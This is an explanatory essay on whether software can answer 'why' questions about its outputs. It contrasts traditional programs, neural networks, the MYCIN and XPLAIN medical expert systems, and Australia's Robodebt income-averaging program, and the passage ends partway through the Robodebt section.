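# Can a neural network say why? Its outputs compared with those of traditional programs

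## What "why" can ask of a program and of a neural network

A traditional computer program is a list of instructions that people wrote. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets by fitting them to examples. Both kinds of software are used to diagnose patients, play chess, calculate debts and screen applicants for credit. When an output surprises people or costs them money, they tend to ask why, and a research field called explainable artificial intelligence has developed to provide answers. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation and complained that researchers in the field mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good.

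"Why" is ambiguous, and a good answer to one meaning can be useless for another. The *process question* is which inputs, steps and tests produced the output. The *counterfactual question* is what change in the input would have produced a different output. The *justification question* is which facts, causes, rules or aims in the domain make the output right.

### A small loan program

Suppose a lender screens applicants with this program:

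```
ratio = debt / income
if ratio > 0.40:
    decision = "refuse"
else:
    decision = "approve"
```

An applicant has a monthly income of 3,000 and owes 1,350 a month. The program divides the debt by the income, gets 0.45, compares that with 0.40, and rejects the application. The record of these values and branches is the *trace* of the run, and it answers the process question completely. The program read no other facts about the applicant, so no others affected the decision.

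To answer the counterfactual question, we also have to solve the test for one of the inputs. With the income fixed, a debt of 1,200 gives a ratio of exactly 0.40, which is not above the limit, so the program would have approved. With the debt fixed, an income of 3,375 would have been enough. Anyone who can read the *branch criterion* (the condition a program tests to decide which step comes next) can work this out on paper.

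The threshold might be 0.40 because a statistician found that defaults climb steeply above that ratio, because a regulator imposed it, because somebody copied it from a competitor, or because somebody mistyped 0.45. The program runs identically in all four cases. A programmer could write the *design rationale*, the reason for putting a rule or threshold into the system, in a comment beside the line, but the computer skips comments, so even a false one would not change the output. Even in a program this transparent, then, the instructions that run contain no answer to the justification question.

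### Explaining an event and justifying a claim

The gap follows an older philosophical distinction, which Hempel drew in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, between why-questions that seek an explanation and why-questions that seek reasons for believing something. Someone who asks "Why did the television apparatus on Ranger VI fail?" already accepts that the spacecraft's cameras failed and wants to know the cause. If someone remarks that a dead man must have had a heart attack, a listener who asks "why?" wants evidence for the remark and doesn't assume it is true. Hempel added that an adequate explanation of an event must also give grounds for believing that the event happened.

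The loan program's trace gives excellent grounds for believing that the program refused the applicant, but none for believing that the applicant would have failed to repay or that a lender ought to turn such people away. The applicant probably wants to dispute those last two claims.

Miller, following Biran and Cotton, defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which likewise need not describe how the decision was actually made. A loan officer might defend the refusal by pointing out that the applicant missed two payments last year. That may be true, and a respectable reason for refusing, but the program never read the payment history. As an account of the process, the justification therefore lacks *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the output.

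The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Miller also discusses, splits "why" into "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, so their roundness has only a "how come?" answer. The roundness of ball bearings also has a "what for?" answer, because designers wanted them round. Unless the 0.40 is a typing slip, it has one too, because somebody put it there for a purpose, even if nobody at the lender can now remember what it was.

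### Why this and not that

Miller concludes in his survey that people who ask why want to know why one thing happened rather than another, usually the one they expected. They seldom want everything that contributed to the event. Miller calls what happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*, terms he takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. People often leave the foil unstated. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" can mean why she did not leave it shut, why she did not open the window instead, or why Michael did not open it for her. "She was hot" explains why she did not leave the door shut, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is an equally good reason to do either.

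*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) and *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) both quote Lipton's rule for properly answering why one thing happened (the fact) rather than another (the foil). The answer should cite a cause of the fact that has no corresponding event in the history of the foil's not happening. This makes answering easier, since the answer can leave out whatever the two histories share.

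The refused applicant can choose from several foils, which are alternative outputs. The answer to "Why was I refused and not approved?" is that the ratio was above 0.40. Answering "Why was I refused when my neighbour on the same income got a loan?" requires the neighbour's debt, and answering "Why was I refused now and not last year?" requires last year's figures. The answer to "Why was I refused outright and not offered a smaller loan?" is that the program has no branch for smaller loans, which is again a matter of design. Once the applicant has named a foil, they can ask a precise counterfactual question, namely what change in the input would have produced that output.

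Some philosophers think the contrastive view claims too much. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber think a person may be curious how a fact fits into the world, with no foil in mind, and that such a person needs an unbroken causal chain. David-Hillel Ruben, cited in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, doubts that all causal explanation is contrastive and thinks the traditional theories could account for it if it were. Software can meet both needs, up to a point, because the curious person can have the whole trace and the applicant with a foil needs perhaps one line of it.

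### Finding the relevant line in a large program

Finding that line is hard in a program with 150,000 lines. Programmers usually set a *breakpoint*, a marked line where the program halts so that they can inspect its variables. To choose the line, they have to guess where the cause is. Ko and Myers report in *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program Output* (2010) that developers' first guesses were wrong almost 90% of the time in their studies.

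Weiser (1981) described a way to narrow the search in *Program Slicing*. The programmer picks a behaviour of the program, such as the value of one variable, and an algorithm reduces the program to a smaller one, the *slice*, that still produces this behaviour. If the loan program also counted the day's applications and printed a letterhead, a slice on `decision` would drop both. No algorithm can find the smallest slice for every program, so Weiser's approximates it by following the flow of data. As Binkley and Gallagher explain in a later chapter, also titled *Program Slicing*, a *dynamic* slice covers the run on one particular input. It is smaller but holds only for that input.

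Programmers already do something like slicing when they debug. *Programmers use slices when debugging* showed that programmers faced with unfamiliar code routinely group statements by the data that connects them, even when those statements are scattered through the program. *Programmers Should Still Use Slices When Debugging* later compared dynamic slicing with statistical debugging, which ranks lines by how strongly they correlate with failing runs. On 37 real and 37 planted bugs in open-source C programs, a programmer would have to examine 14% of the code (42 lines) before reaching the defect with dynamic slicing, and 30% (157 lines) with statistical debugging.

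The Whyline starts from a program's visible output, whereas a slicing tool still needs someone to choose the variable. Ko and Myers, in *Designing the Whyline* (2004), built the first version for Alice, a simple language for animated 3D worlds. When users see something odd, they press a "why" button and pick a question from a menu that the tool generates from the program. One user was building a Pac-Man game and expected Pac to shrink when the ghost touched him. When he did not, she selected "why didn't Pac resize". The tool displayed the condition for resizing, its value (false), and the earlier event that had made it false, which was Pac eating the big dot.

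In Ko and Myers's earlier studies of Alice programmers, 68% of the recorded questions were "why didn't" questions. The programmers asked these only about code that might plausibly have run. This fits Miller's description of people who expected one thing and got another. In the user test, five people built the Pac-Man game with the Whyline in 90 minutes each, and four had earlier built it without the tool in the same time. In six debugging situations that both groups met, the Whyline cut the time by a factor of 7.8, and its users finished 40% more of the tasks. The exact factor deserves little weight because the groups were small and Ko and Myers were improving the tool between sessions.

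A later version faced a harder test with Java, a language used for professional software. In *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (2009), Ko and Myers describe how it records a trace while the program runs, then lets the user click on anything on the screen and ask about it. In a painting program that draws strokes in the wrong colour, asking why a line has its colour leads the user to the instruction that created the colour. There the user can see that the blue component takes its value from the green slider.

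Twenty master's students in software engineering then looked for the causes of two real bugs in ArgoUML, a design application of 150,000 lines that none of them knew. Half used the Whyline and half used breakpoints, in otherwise identical interfaces, with 30 minutes for each bug. One task concerned removing an unneeded checkbox. All ten Whyline users and three of the others succeeded, and the Whyline users were twice as fast. The harder task was to find out why a list showed only one of two classes with the same name. Four Whyline users succeeded and nobody in the other group did. Participants could not edit the code, which is a common way to test a hunch, and Ko and Myers concede that this may have exaggerated the difference. They also found that the students hardly ever asked "why didn't", possibly because the tool could take up to a minute to answer, so the 68% from Alice may not generalize.

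In the harder task, the Whyline stopped helping once students had found the faulty code, and they still took a long time to see what was wrong with it. Ko and Myers say this is because the tool gives only the causes of output and has no information about the program's intended behaviour. ArgoUML gathered the class names in a set, which keeps only one copy of each item, so the second "MyClass" disappeared, and whether that is a bug depends on what the list is for.

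Such knowledge is mostly in people's heads. For *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams* (2007), Ko, DeLine and Venolia watched 17 developers at Microsoft and found that "why was this code implemented this way?" was among the questions that most often went unanswered. In most cases only a coworker knew. One developer said that after long design meetings ended in agreement, "what never gets written in the spec is why we decided on that". *DevTales*, by Allen, Park and Kelleher, reports that version histories also generally fail to convey the original developer's reasoning. The rules of the medical program MYCIN likewise left out the reasoning behind them. Good tools can therefore answer the process question about traditional software, but answering the justification question often depends on whether someone who knows is still around to ask.

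### How a neural network computes

A neural network consists of *units*. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights*, adds the results together with one further number (the *bias*), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, written max(0, z), which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. With one *hidden* layer between input and output, and leaving out any final bias, the calculation is

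f(x) = a₁·σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂·σ(w₂·x + b₂) + …

where σ is the nonlinear function, the w's are incoming weights, the b's are biases and the a's are outgoing weights.

A network for the loan decision might have two hidden units. The weights below are invented, and income and debt are in thousands.

```
h1    = max(0,  1.7·debt − 0.5·income + 0.1)
h2    = max(0, −0.8·debt + 0.6·income − 0.3)
score = 1.2·h1 − 0.9·h2 − 0.4        (refuse if score > 0)
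```

For the applicant with an income of 3,000 and a debt of 1,350, h1 is 0.895, h2 is 0.42 and the score is 0.296, so the network refuses. With a debt of 1,200, the score falls to −0.118 and the network approves. At this income, the decision changes from approval to refusal at a debt of about 1,243.

The network thus has a trace as complete as the program's, and for two inputs the counterfactual question is no harder, but the trace is much less useful to a reader. In the program, `ratio` is the share of income that goes on debt, and a loan officer can form an opinion about it. In the network, h1 is 1.7 times the debt, less half the income, plus 0.1, a quantity with no name or use outside the network. The Java Whyline builds its questions from the names programmers chose, and Ko and Myers warn that poor names make for poor questions. Here the only question would be "why did h1 = 0.895?".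 Slicing would not help much either. Each unit in a layer like this takes in every input, so a slice backwards from the score keeps almost everything apart from units that output zero.

### Where the weights come from

Training sets a network's weights, rather than a person typing them in. It starts from arbitrary values, compares the network's outputs with the right answers for a set of examples, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For example, suppose a model has a single weight, w = 0.5, and predicts w·x. When x = 2 and the correct answer is 3, it predicts 1, and the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. The slope of that error with respect to w is 2·(1 − 3)·2 = −8, so raising w lowers the error. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope moves w from 0.5 to 0.9. The prediction becomes 1.8 and the squared error falls to 1.44. Training a real network repeats this for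 all its weights over many examples.

We can therefore fully answer "How come this weight is 0.9?" by citing the starting value, the examples and the size of the step, but we can say little in answer to "What is it for?" except that it reduced the error. In Dennett's terms, a *fitted parameter* is closer to a planet than to a ball bearing, although people chose the examples and the measure of error, and may have had good reasons for both.

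The 0.40 could also have been fitted rather than typed, if a statistician had searched past loans for the cut-off that best separates borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted. Even then, the lender could check the number against other lenders' experience, or argue about it with a regulator, because it limits a quantity they all understand.

### Why a single weight has no fixed meaning

One might hope to read the weights directly and treat a large one as a sign of an important input. Take two networks with one hidden unit each:

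3·max(0, 2x − 4)  and  1.5·max(0, 4x − 8)

At x = 3, the hidden unit outputs 2 in the left network and 4 in the right one, and both networks output 6. Their outputs also match at every other x, because 4x − 8 is twice 2x − 4 and the halved outgoing weight cancels the doubling. It is therefore pointless to ask whether the "real" incoming weight is 2 or 4.

The trick works for any unit whose nonlinear function satisfies σ(αz) = α·σ(z) for positive α, as ReLU does. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states that multiplying such a unit's incoming weights and bias by α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α, doesn't change what the network computes. The order of the units in a layer is also arbitrary, since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter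 Symmetries* (2026) counts d independent scale factors and d! orderings for a layer of d hidden units. Ten units have 3,628,800 orderings. Reordering works with any nonlinear function, but rescaling fails for some common ones, such as the sigmoid and tanh.

*Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) notes that networks trained on the same data from different starting points end up with parameters that are far apart but express similar functions. Matching up the networks' units may remove some of that distance.

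Programs have some of this freedom too. A programmer could replace the loan test with `5·debt > 2·income` and every decision would stay the same. But the original test also has a convention, the name `ratio` and the unit it implies, which the next reader can pick up. The networks have some stable facts as well. In both versions of the small example, the unit switches on at x = 2, and beyond that point the output rises by 6 each time x increases by 1 (3 times 2, or 1.5 times 4). Anyone looking for meaning has to look at combinations like these, and in some networks researchers have recovered it from groups of units.

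A lender who cannot interpret a single weight may still be able to justify the network's refusals. Suppose the lender tests the network on past borrowers left out of the training data, and nine in ten of those it would have refused did default. That is evidence that the present applicant would default too. It is a reason for belief in Hempel's sense, the same sort of reason a statistician might give for 0.40. The evidence comes from the lender's records, and the value of h1 adds nothing to it. The applicant may still not be content, because according to Miller, people find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying as an explanation unless they are also given a cause for the generalisation itself.

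## Medical expert systems that could show their steps but not justify their rules

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on which organisms were probably causing an infection and which antibiotics to prescribe. It was an early *expert system*, a program that applies rules obtained from human specialists. Whenever it asked for a fact about the patient, the physician could type WHY and see the rule that needed the answer. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* mentions a survey of 200 physicians that found good explanations to be the most important requirement for a computer consultant. Like the trace of the toy loan program, however, MYCIN's explanations ended at its rules, which mostly did not include the reasons behind them.

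### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

Most of MYCIN's medical knowledge was written as if-then rules. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives the example of rule 009, which applies to an organism that is round and Gram-negative (it does not hold a certain dye). The rule concludes that the organism is *Neisseria*, with a *certainty factor* of 0.8, which is how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold. When several rules supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined their certainty factors. In one consultation, the user had suggested *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.3, and three rules then raised it to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74.

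Certainty factors look like probabilities but aren't. In that same consultation, *Bacteroides*, another candidate for the organism's identity, had a certainty factor of 0.7. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) explains that the factors in MYCIN's causal rules generally mixed judgements of probability with judgements of cost and benefit. A high number could therefore mean that an organism was likely or that failing to treat it would be dangerous, and the rule did not record which.

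MYCIN worked by *backward chaining*, starting from a goal and looking for rules that could achieve it. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that draw conclusions about identity. If a condition in one of those rules was unsettled, settling it became a new goal with its own rules, and this continued until MYCIN needed something that only the physician could supply. MYCIN's trace was a *history tree* that stored each goal, the rules it had tried, and why any of them had failed.

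### What WHY meant

WHY began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's designers, had added a command named RULE, which displayed the rule behind the current question in LISP code. As *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts, the group realised that an English version would give physicians a partial justification for the question. Randall Davis later renamed the command WHY and let users repeat it to move up from goal to goal. He also added HOW, which works in the opposite direction to show where a fact came from.

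Clancey reproduces a session about a patient called J. Smith, who has bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Question 23 asks whether Smith is a *compromised host*, someone with weakened defences against infection. The physician types WHY three times, and each time MYCIN displays the next rule up:

```
Which organisms are causing the infection?
  rule 543 needs to know: is Smith taking corticosteroids?
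    rule 395 needs to know: is Smith immunosuppressed?
      rule 343 needs to know: is Smith a compromised host?   (question 23)
```

Rules 343 and 395 work by exclusion. Under rule 343, a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. Under rule 395, a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids, which are drugs that dampen the immune system. The answer finally matters in rule 543, the "steroids rule", which in slightly reworded form is:

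```
IF    the infection needing treatment is meningitis
AND   there is only circumstantial evidence in this case
AND   the meningitis is bacterial
AND   the patient is taking corticosteroids
THEN  the cause may be E. coli (0.4), Klebsiella pneumoniae (0.2)
      or Pseudomonas aeruginosa (0.1)
```

The physician answers no. MYCIN concludes that Smith is not immunosuppressed, then that Smith has had no steroids, and rule 543 fails on its last condition. After the consultation, the physician asks how MYCIN established that there were no steroids, and it cites rule 395 and question 23. The trace shows that MYCIN never asked about steroids and inferred their absence from one answer about Smith's general defences. If Smith was in fact taking steroids and the physician had forgotten, somebody could catch the mistake by reading the trace.

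MYCIN always interpreted WHY as asking which rule needed a fact and what goal that rule served. Davis pointed out that the program lacked the knowledge to answer the question in any other sense. A physician who wondered why steroids should point to *E. coli* could not find out by typing WHY again, because each repetition gave a broader goal rather than the reason for a rule.

MYCIN could also answer some counterfactual questions. It accepted questions in ordinary English, including why it had ruled out an alternative such as streptococcus. In an example from Scott and colleagues, it replied that only rule 033 could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and that the rule required a round organism, whereas this one was definitely a rod. A round organism would have removed that obstacle, but the reply did not show whether the rule's other conditions would have held. To find out how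 the prescription would have changed, a physician would have had to run the consultation again with different answers.

### The tetracycline rule

Another of MYCIN's rules forbids prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight years old. If the patient is six, the answer to the process question is that MYCIN excludes the drug because the patient is under eight. The answer to the counterfactual question is that the rule would not have applied to a patient of eight. But a parent or a medical student would not learn from either answer what tetracycline does to children.

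Clancey supplies the missing steps, which run roughly as follows:

```
a young child takes tetracycline
  → the drug binds in growing bones and teeth (chelation)
  → the permanent teeth are discoloured
  → this is an unwanted change to the body
  → so do not prescribe the drug
```

The rule omits all three intermediate steps, which differ in kind. Chemistry and child development explain why the teeth discolour, but the objection to discoloured teeth is social. Clancey remarks that nobody feels compelled to ask why people don't want black teeth. The chemical explanation could continue down to the theory of chemical bonds, but most listeners are satisfied much sooner, once the explanation reaches something they already accept.

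The missing steps affect treatment. Clancey points out that tetracycline won't kill the patient but the infection might, so a physician may have to prescribe the drug and accept discoloured teeth. Someone who knows only the rule can't tell when to break it. The rule could have the same wording if tetracycline stopped children's hearts, and breaking it would then be much more dangerous.

The threshold is also hard to assess from the rule alone. *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), which looks back on the project, gives the limit in the same rule as 7 years. Choosing between the two limits requires knowing when the drug stops marking permanent teeth and how much marking is acceptable.

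Clancey joined the project in January 1975, and by April he was writing an essay about why the tetracycline rule was so difficult to understand. He knew what all the words meant but not why the rule was correct. He wondered in what sense MYCIN was reasoning if it did not understand the rule either. He had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". By 1993 he thought a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know".

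### What the rules left out

The gaps became a practical problem when Clancey built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. MYCIN had done well in formal evaluations, and its explanation commands already existed, so the job looked like a matter of connecting the two. He found it "completely surprising" how little those commands could do for a student. Working through the rules as a teacher would, he concluded that they have four kinds of justification:

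| Kind | Example of a rule in MYCIN | What makes it right |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A Gram-negative, anaerobic rod may be *Bacteroides* (0.6) | Properties that members of the class share |
| Causal | Do not give tetracycline to a child under 8 | A process that leads from the condition to the effect |
| World fact | A male patient is not pregnant | Common knowledge about people |
| Definition | A patient who swallowed a poorly absorbed drug did not get it in adequate amounts | The meaning of "adequate": enough of the drug in the body |

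A rule that states an identification, a world fact or a definition can usually be justified by pointing out that it is one. Causal rules need more justification, and how much an expert can give depends on the state of medicine. Clancey, following Peter Szolovits, distinguishes causal links whose mechanism is well understood, causal links where doctors know only the direction of causation, and correlations whose underlying process nobody understands. For a rule based on such a correlation, even the best-informed expert could offer only a statistical justification, as a lender might for a neural network.

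Justifying each rule would still not explain everything MYCIN did, so Clancey divides the missing knowledge into *support*, *structure* and *strategy*. For the steroids rule, the support is that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can infect the patient. The structure is the set of categories that connects the rule to others. Taking steroids is one way of being a compromised host, and the organisms in the rule's conclusion are among the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. The strategy is the plan that makes the rule worth trying at this point, which here is to look for factors that widen the range of possible diagnoses.

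The people who wrote the rules had used much of this knowledge, but in ways that the trace could not reveal. In one rule, alcoholism counts as evidence for certain organisms if the patient is over 17. The rule writers included the age condition because they assumed that children are not alcoholics, so MYCIN would not need to ask. A display of the rule lists age as one of five conditions, although it is not evidence about bacteria.

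MYCIN's trace also showed the order of its steps accurately without showing whether that order was deliberate. The program established that a patient had meningitis before checking whether the meningitis was bacterial, because its rule writers had chosen to order those conditions from general to specific. But it could ask about alcoholism before steroids only because it tried rules in numerical order, and the alcoholism rule, number 535, came before the steroids rule.

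Clancey and his colleagues then reorganised MYCIN's rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which states the strategy separately in general terms. One instruction is to pursue the unusual causes of a disease, if there are any. For bacterial meningitis, the program looks up which organisms are labelled "unusual causes" and investigates those. It can therefore connect a question about a rare organism with a plan that a student could reuse for other diseases. To build NEOMYCIN, the team spent many hours with the people who had written the rules, finding out what the various conditions were for. The system still lacked support knowledge, the causal models or statistics that would justify its rules. Clancey compared six expert systems, including NEOMYCIN, and found that none contained this knowledge.

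Some justifications could be added. Clancey describes a small program that restates the data in MYCIN's 40 rules about bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. For the alcoholism rule, it prints that drinkers can draw organisms from the mouth and throat into their lungs, and that alcoholism weakens their defences. The program could print this because someone had worked out which step each piece of evidence supports.

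### Experts who could not say why

Even the specialists sometimes lacked the support knowledge. Clancey reports that physicians very often could not explain why rules they believed and followed were correct. In other cases they gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were evidently not reciting steps they consciously used. He gives no count, so it is unclear how often this happened, but his explanation is plausible. The steps from tetracycline to discoloured teeth are the same for every child, so a doctor has no need to go through them with each patient, and some doctors may never have learned them.

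A remembered reason can also be wrong. Medical students learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. According to Clancey, biological research has since discredited this explanation, although the sign remains useful. A program that printed the explanation would have given students a clear but false justification for a good rule.

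Neither doctors nor programs need the reasons behind a rule in ordinary cases, but the reasons become important when a case doesn't fit. Clancey mentions a San Francisco Bay Area outbreak of meningitis from *Coccidioides*, a fungus that patients normally encounter by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley. These patients had not travelled, because unusual winds had carried the fungus to them. A doctor who knows why travel matters can work this out, while a rule that only checks for travel would make the right diagnosis seem less likely.

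In the 1970s, Clancey thought of a justification as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. By 1993, he saw such accounts as design rationales that people compose after the fact. They help later readers interpret why someone wrote a rule and improve it, but they do not prove it correct. He added in the 1993 notes that people can find any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances change, and that a good rationale should include what was wrong with the previous version in use.

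Clancey's revision seems right about the decision to have a rule at all and about where to set its threshold. A new antibiotic without the side effect could make the tetracycline rule pointless without making it false. The revision fits the causal steps less well, since whether the drug discolours growing teeth doesn't depend on what anyone wrote down in 1975. But even there the written rationale is only a claim, useful mainly because it shows a sceptical reader what to check.

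### Rebuilding a digitalis adviser from its reasons

One way to keep reasons from being forgotten or left unrecorded is to make the program depend on them. Swartout (1983) tried this in *XPLAIN* with a program that advised on digitalis, a group of drugs that strengthen and steady the heartbeat. The helpful dose is not far below the poisonous one, and patients vary greatly in their sensitivity. Researchers at MIT had already built a program that lowered the dose for sensitive patients, and it performed excellently, according to an introduction to Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*.

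The older adviser generated explanations by translating its code into English. Its explanation of how it dealt with high blood calcium was that it set the "factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" to 0.75. Its explanation for myxedema, a thyroid disease, mostly described moving the word "myxedema" from one internal list to another. Part of the problem was that the explanations followed the code faithfully, and much of the code was bookkeeping.

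In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows use the adviser and ask aloud any questions they had. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout, who answered the questions himself, explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The trials were informal and he did not analyse them statistically, but they gave him examples of people asking for medical reasons that no translation of the code could provide.

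A programmer could simply type such reasons in next to the code, for the computer to display on request. Swartout objects that people can then change the code and forget the text, or the reverse, so that the program does one thing and claims another. XPLAIN avoids this by deriving both from the same material. Its *domain model* contains facts about the heart and the drug, such as that high calcium increases *automaticity*, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Its *domain principles* are general methods for getting things done. An automatic programmer, the *Writer*, combines the two to produce the adviser's code, and it keeps a record of how each piece of code came from a broader goal. Part of that record looks like this, in simplified form:

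```
administer digitalis
  anticipate toxicity
    if blood calcium is high, reduce the dose; otherwise keep it
      is calcium above 11?
      new dose = old dose × 0.8
```

The Writer begins with the goal of administering digitalis and breaks it into smaller ones, including anticipating toxicity. For this it finds a principle that applies to any drug: if something about the patient causes a danger that more of the drug would also cause, the dose should be reduced. The principle doesn't name specific findings, so the Writer searches the domain model for ones that fit. High calcium and more digitalis both increase automaticity, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Low potassium fits in the same way. The Writer produces one test for calcium and another for potassium, each with its own dose reduction.

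The Writer then has to decide what the adviser should do when a patient has both problems. Reducing the dose twice makes sense only if having both problems is worse than having one and neither causes the other. If one caused the other, the adviser would count the same problem twice. The Writer checks these points in the domain model. It also makes each reduction a multiplication, because repeated subtraction could produce a negative dose. It then breaks down the remaining goals until only simple operations are left.

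When the finished adviser ran on a patient with a calcium level of 13, it found that the level was above the threshold of 11 and multiplied the dose of 0.25 by 0.8, which gave 0.20. The patient had neither low potassium nor heart muscle disease, so it reduced the dose no further. With a calcium level of 11 or less, the dose would have stayed at 0.25.

When a physician asks why the adviser needs the calcium level, XPLAIN gives an answer in three parts, each from a different source. The answer begins with the goal one level up in the Writer's record, which is to anticipate digitalis toxicity. It then gives the facts from the domain model that matched the principle, namely that high calcium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which can lead to fibrillation. Last comes the step itself, in which the adviser reduces the dose if calcium is high. Labels in the principles mark bookkeeping steps,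 so XPLAIN can leave them out for doctors and include them for programmers.

The causal part of the answer is both a justification and a faithful account of how the code came about. If the fact about calcium had been missing from the model, the Writer would not have produced the calcium test. If somebody corrects the model and runs the Writer again, the code and the explanation change together.

Working this way also exposed an error in the older adviser, which had treated myxedema as a condition that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis, like high calcium, and multiplied the dose by 0.67. The program's trace had correctly described every step of this mistaken procedure. When Swartout and his colleagues tried to fit myxedema into the causal model, it did not combine with the other conditions as the principle required. They went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema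 slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body, but does not increase sensitivity to it. The adviser should therefore handle myxedema in a different part of the calculation.

XPLAIN left a lot unjustified. Its causal model records that high calcium is dangerous but not how dangerous, and when the Writer needed such a number, it prompted the developer to type one in. The older adviser reduced the dose by a factor of 0.75 when calcium exceeded 10, while the examples from the new one use 0.8 and 11. A patient with a level of 10.5 would get a reduction from the old program and none from the new, and the causal model gives no reason to prefer either result. To judge whether a patient already has digitalis poisoning, the adviser multiplies its score for highly specific signs by 4, for moderately specific signs by 2 and for non-specific signs by 1. XPLAIN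 can display the formula and state what each weight is for, but the developer would have to explain why the first weight is 4 and not 3.

Swartout lists other limitations. XPLAIN could not explain the checks that allowed two reductions in a row, although whether two conditions make each other worse is a medical question. He had also rebuilt only parts of the older adviser. His evidence that the new explanations are better is a set of printed examples. They are convincing for the cases they cover, but he reports no trial in which physicians used the explanations to catch bad advice.

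### Names that pass for understanding

When a program explains itself in fluent medical English, it is easy to believe that it understands medicine. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, had already warned fellow researchers about a version of this mistake. He criticises programmers who call a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND", in a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes via the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. By choosing that name, they assume what they need to demonstrate, and they may mislead themselves before anyone else. He suggests that they call the loop "G0034" and see whether they can still convince anybody that it understands something.

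*Truly Part of You* describes another of his examples, a program that links the symbol HAPPINESS to the symbol STATE-OF-MIND to represent the idea that happiness is a state of mind. If a programmer renames the second symbol G1073, the program contains the much less impressive statement that happiness is a G1073, though the computer can process it exactly as before.

MYCIN's rules do poorly on this test. With the names replaced, the tetracycline rule forbids G12 when G7 is below 8. The replacement removes everything a reader associates with children and antibiotics, but nothing that the program used. Clancey noticed that MYCIN did not contain the statement that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Readers of its explanations supplied this themselves, along with most of what made the explanations sound sensible. The command WHY is open to the same objection, since its earlier name, RULE, described what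 it displayed more accurately.

The names mattered, though, because they connected the program to medicine through a physician who understood them. To answer question 23, the physician had to read "compromised host" and examine a patient. A question about G31 would have produced no useful answer.

XPLAIN retains more information when meaningful names are replaced with arbitrary ones. Suppose automaticity is renamed G207. The model still records that high calcium and digitalis each lead to G207, and that G207 leads to something dangerous. The Writer uses exactly this pattern to decide that the dose should be reduced, so the causal explanation describes relations that contributed to the decision, whatever they are called. The people who entered those relations had to make sure that they hold in a human heart.

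Swartout considered a system that would analyse finished code and infer the principles behind it, so that someone could write the program first and recover the reasons later. He thought that it would need about as much medical knowledge as XPLAIN, and that it would often find several possible reasons for the same piece of code. For example, a reader could easily mistake the age condition in MYCIN's alcoholism rule for a medical finding about adults. Clancey's team resolved such ambiguities by asking the people who wrote the rules, who were still available. The 4 in the toxicity formula, or the limit of 8 years for tetracycline, can be justified only if somebody wrote down the reason while building the system, remembers it, or is willing to go back to the medical evidence and work out a new one.

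## An Australian welfare program with a simple formula and no lawful basis

MYCIN's tetracycline rule had a good reason behind it, though the program did not contain that reason. The Australian government program commonly called Robodebt had a central rule that anyone could follow, but the law did not allow it. From July 2015 to November 2019, the program looked for people who had received too much in welfare benefits and demanded the money back. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), a Federal Court judgment, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and had recovered about 751 million from about 381,000 of them.

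### Spreading a year's income over 26 fortnights

Many Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, so recipients reported their earnings every two weeks to Centrelink, the agency that pays them. Someone who earned nothing in one fortnight could get help then, even if they had earned well earlier in the year.

The tax office had a second, coarser record of the same people's wages. Employers reported how much they had paid a worker over a period, which they could give as the whole financial year. The department that ran Centrelink had compared the two records for years. Before Robodebt, when the records did not match, an officer checked the person's file, contacted them and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for detailed pay records. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year in this way. A royal commission, a type of public inquiry, later examined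 what changed, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the overview of its report.

Robodebt removed most of this work. The software sent the recipient a letter about the mismatch, with a request to confirm or correct the employer's figure. If the recipient confirmed it, did not reply or could not explain the difference, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period and recalculated the benefit for each one. Any amount paid above the recalculated benefit became a debt, to which the department could add a 10% penalty. The department planned 866,857 of these reviews for the first three financial years.

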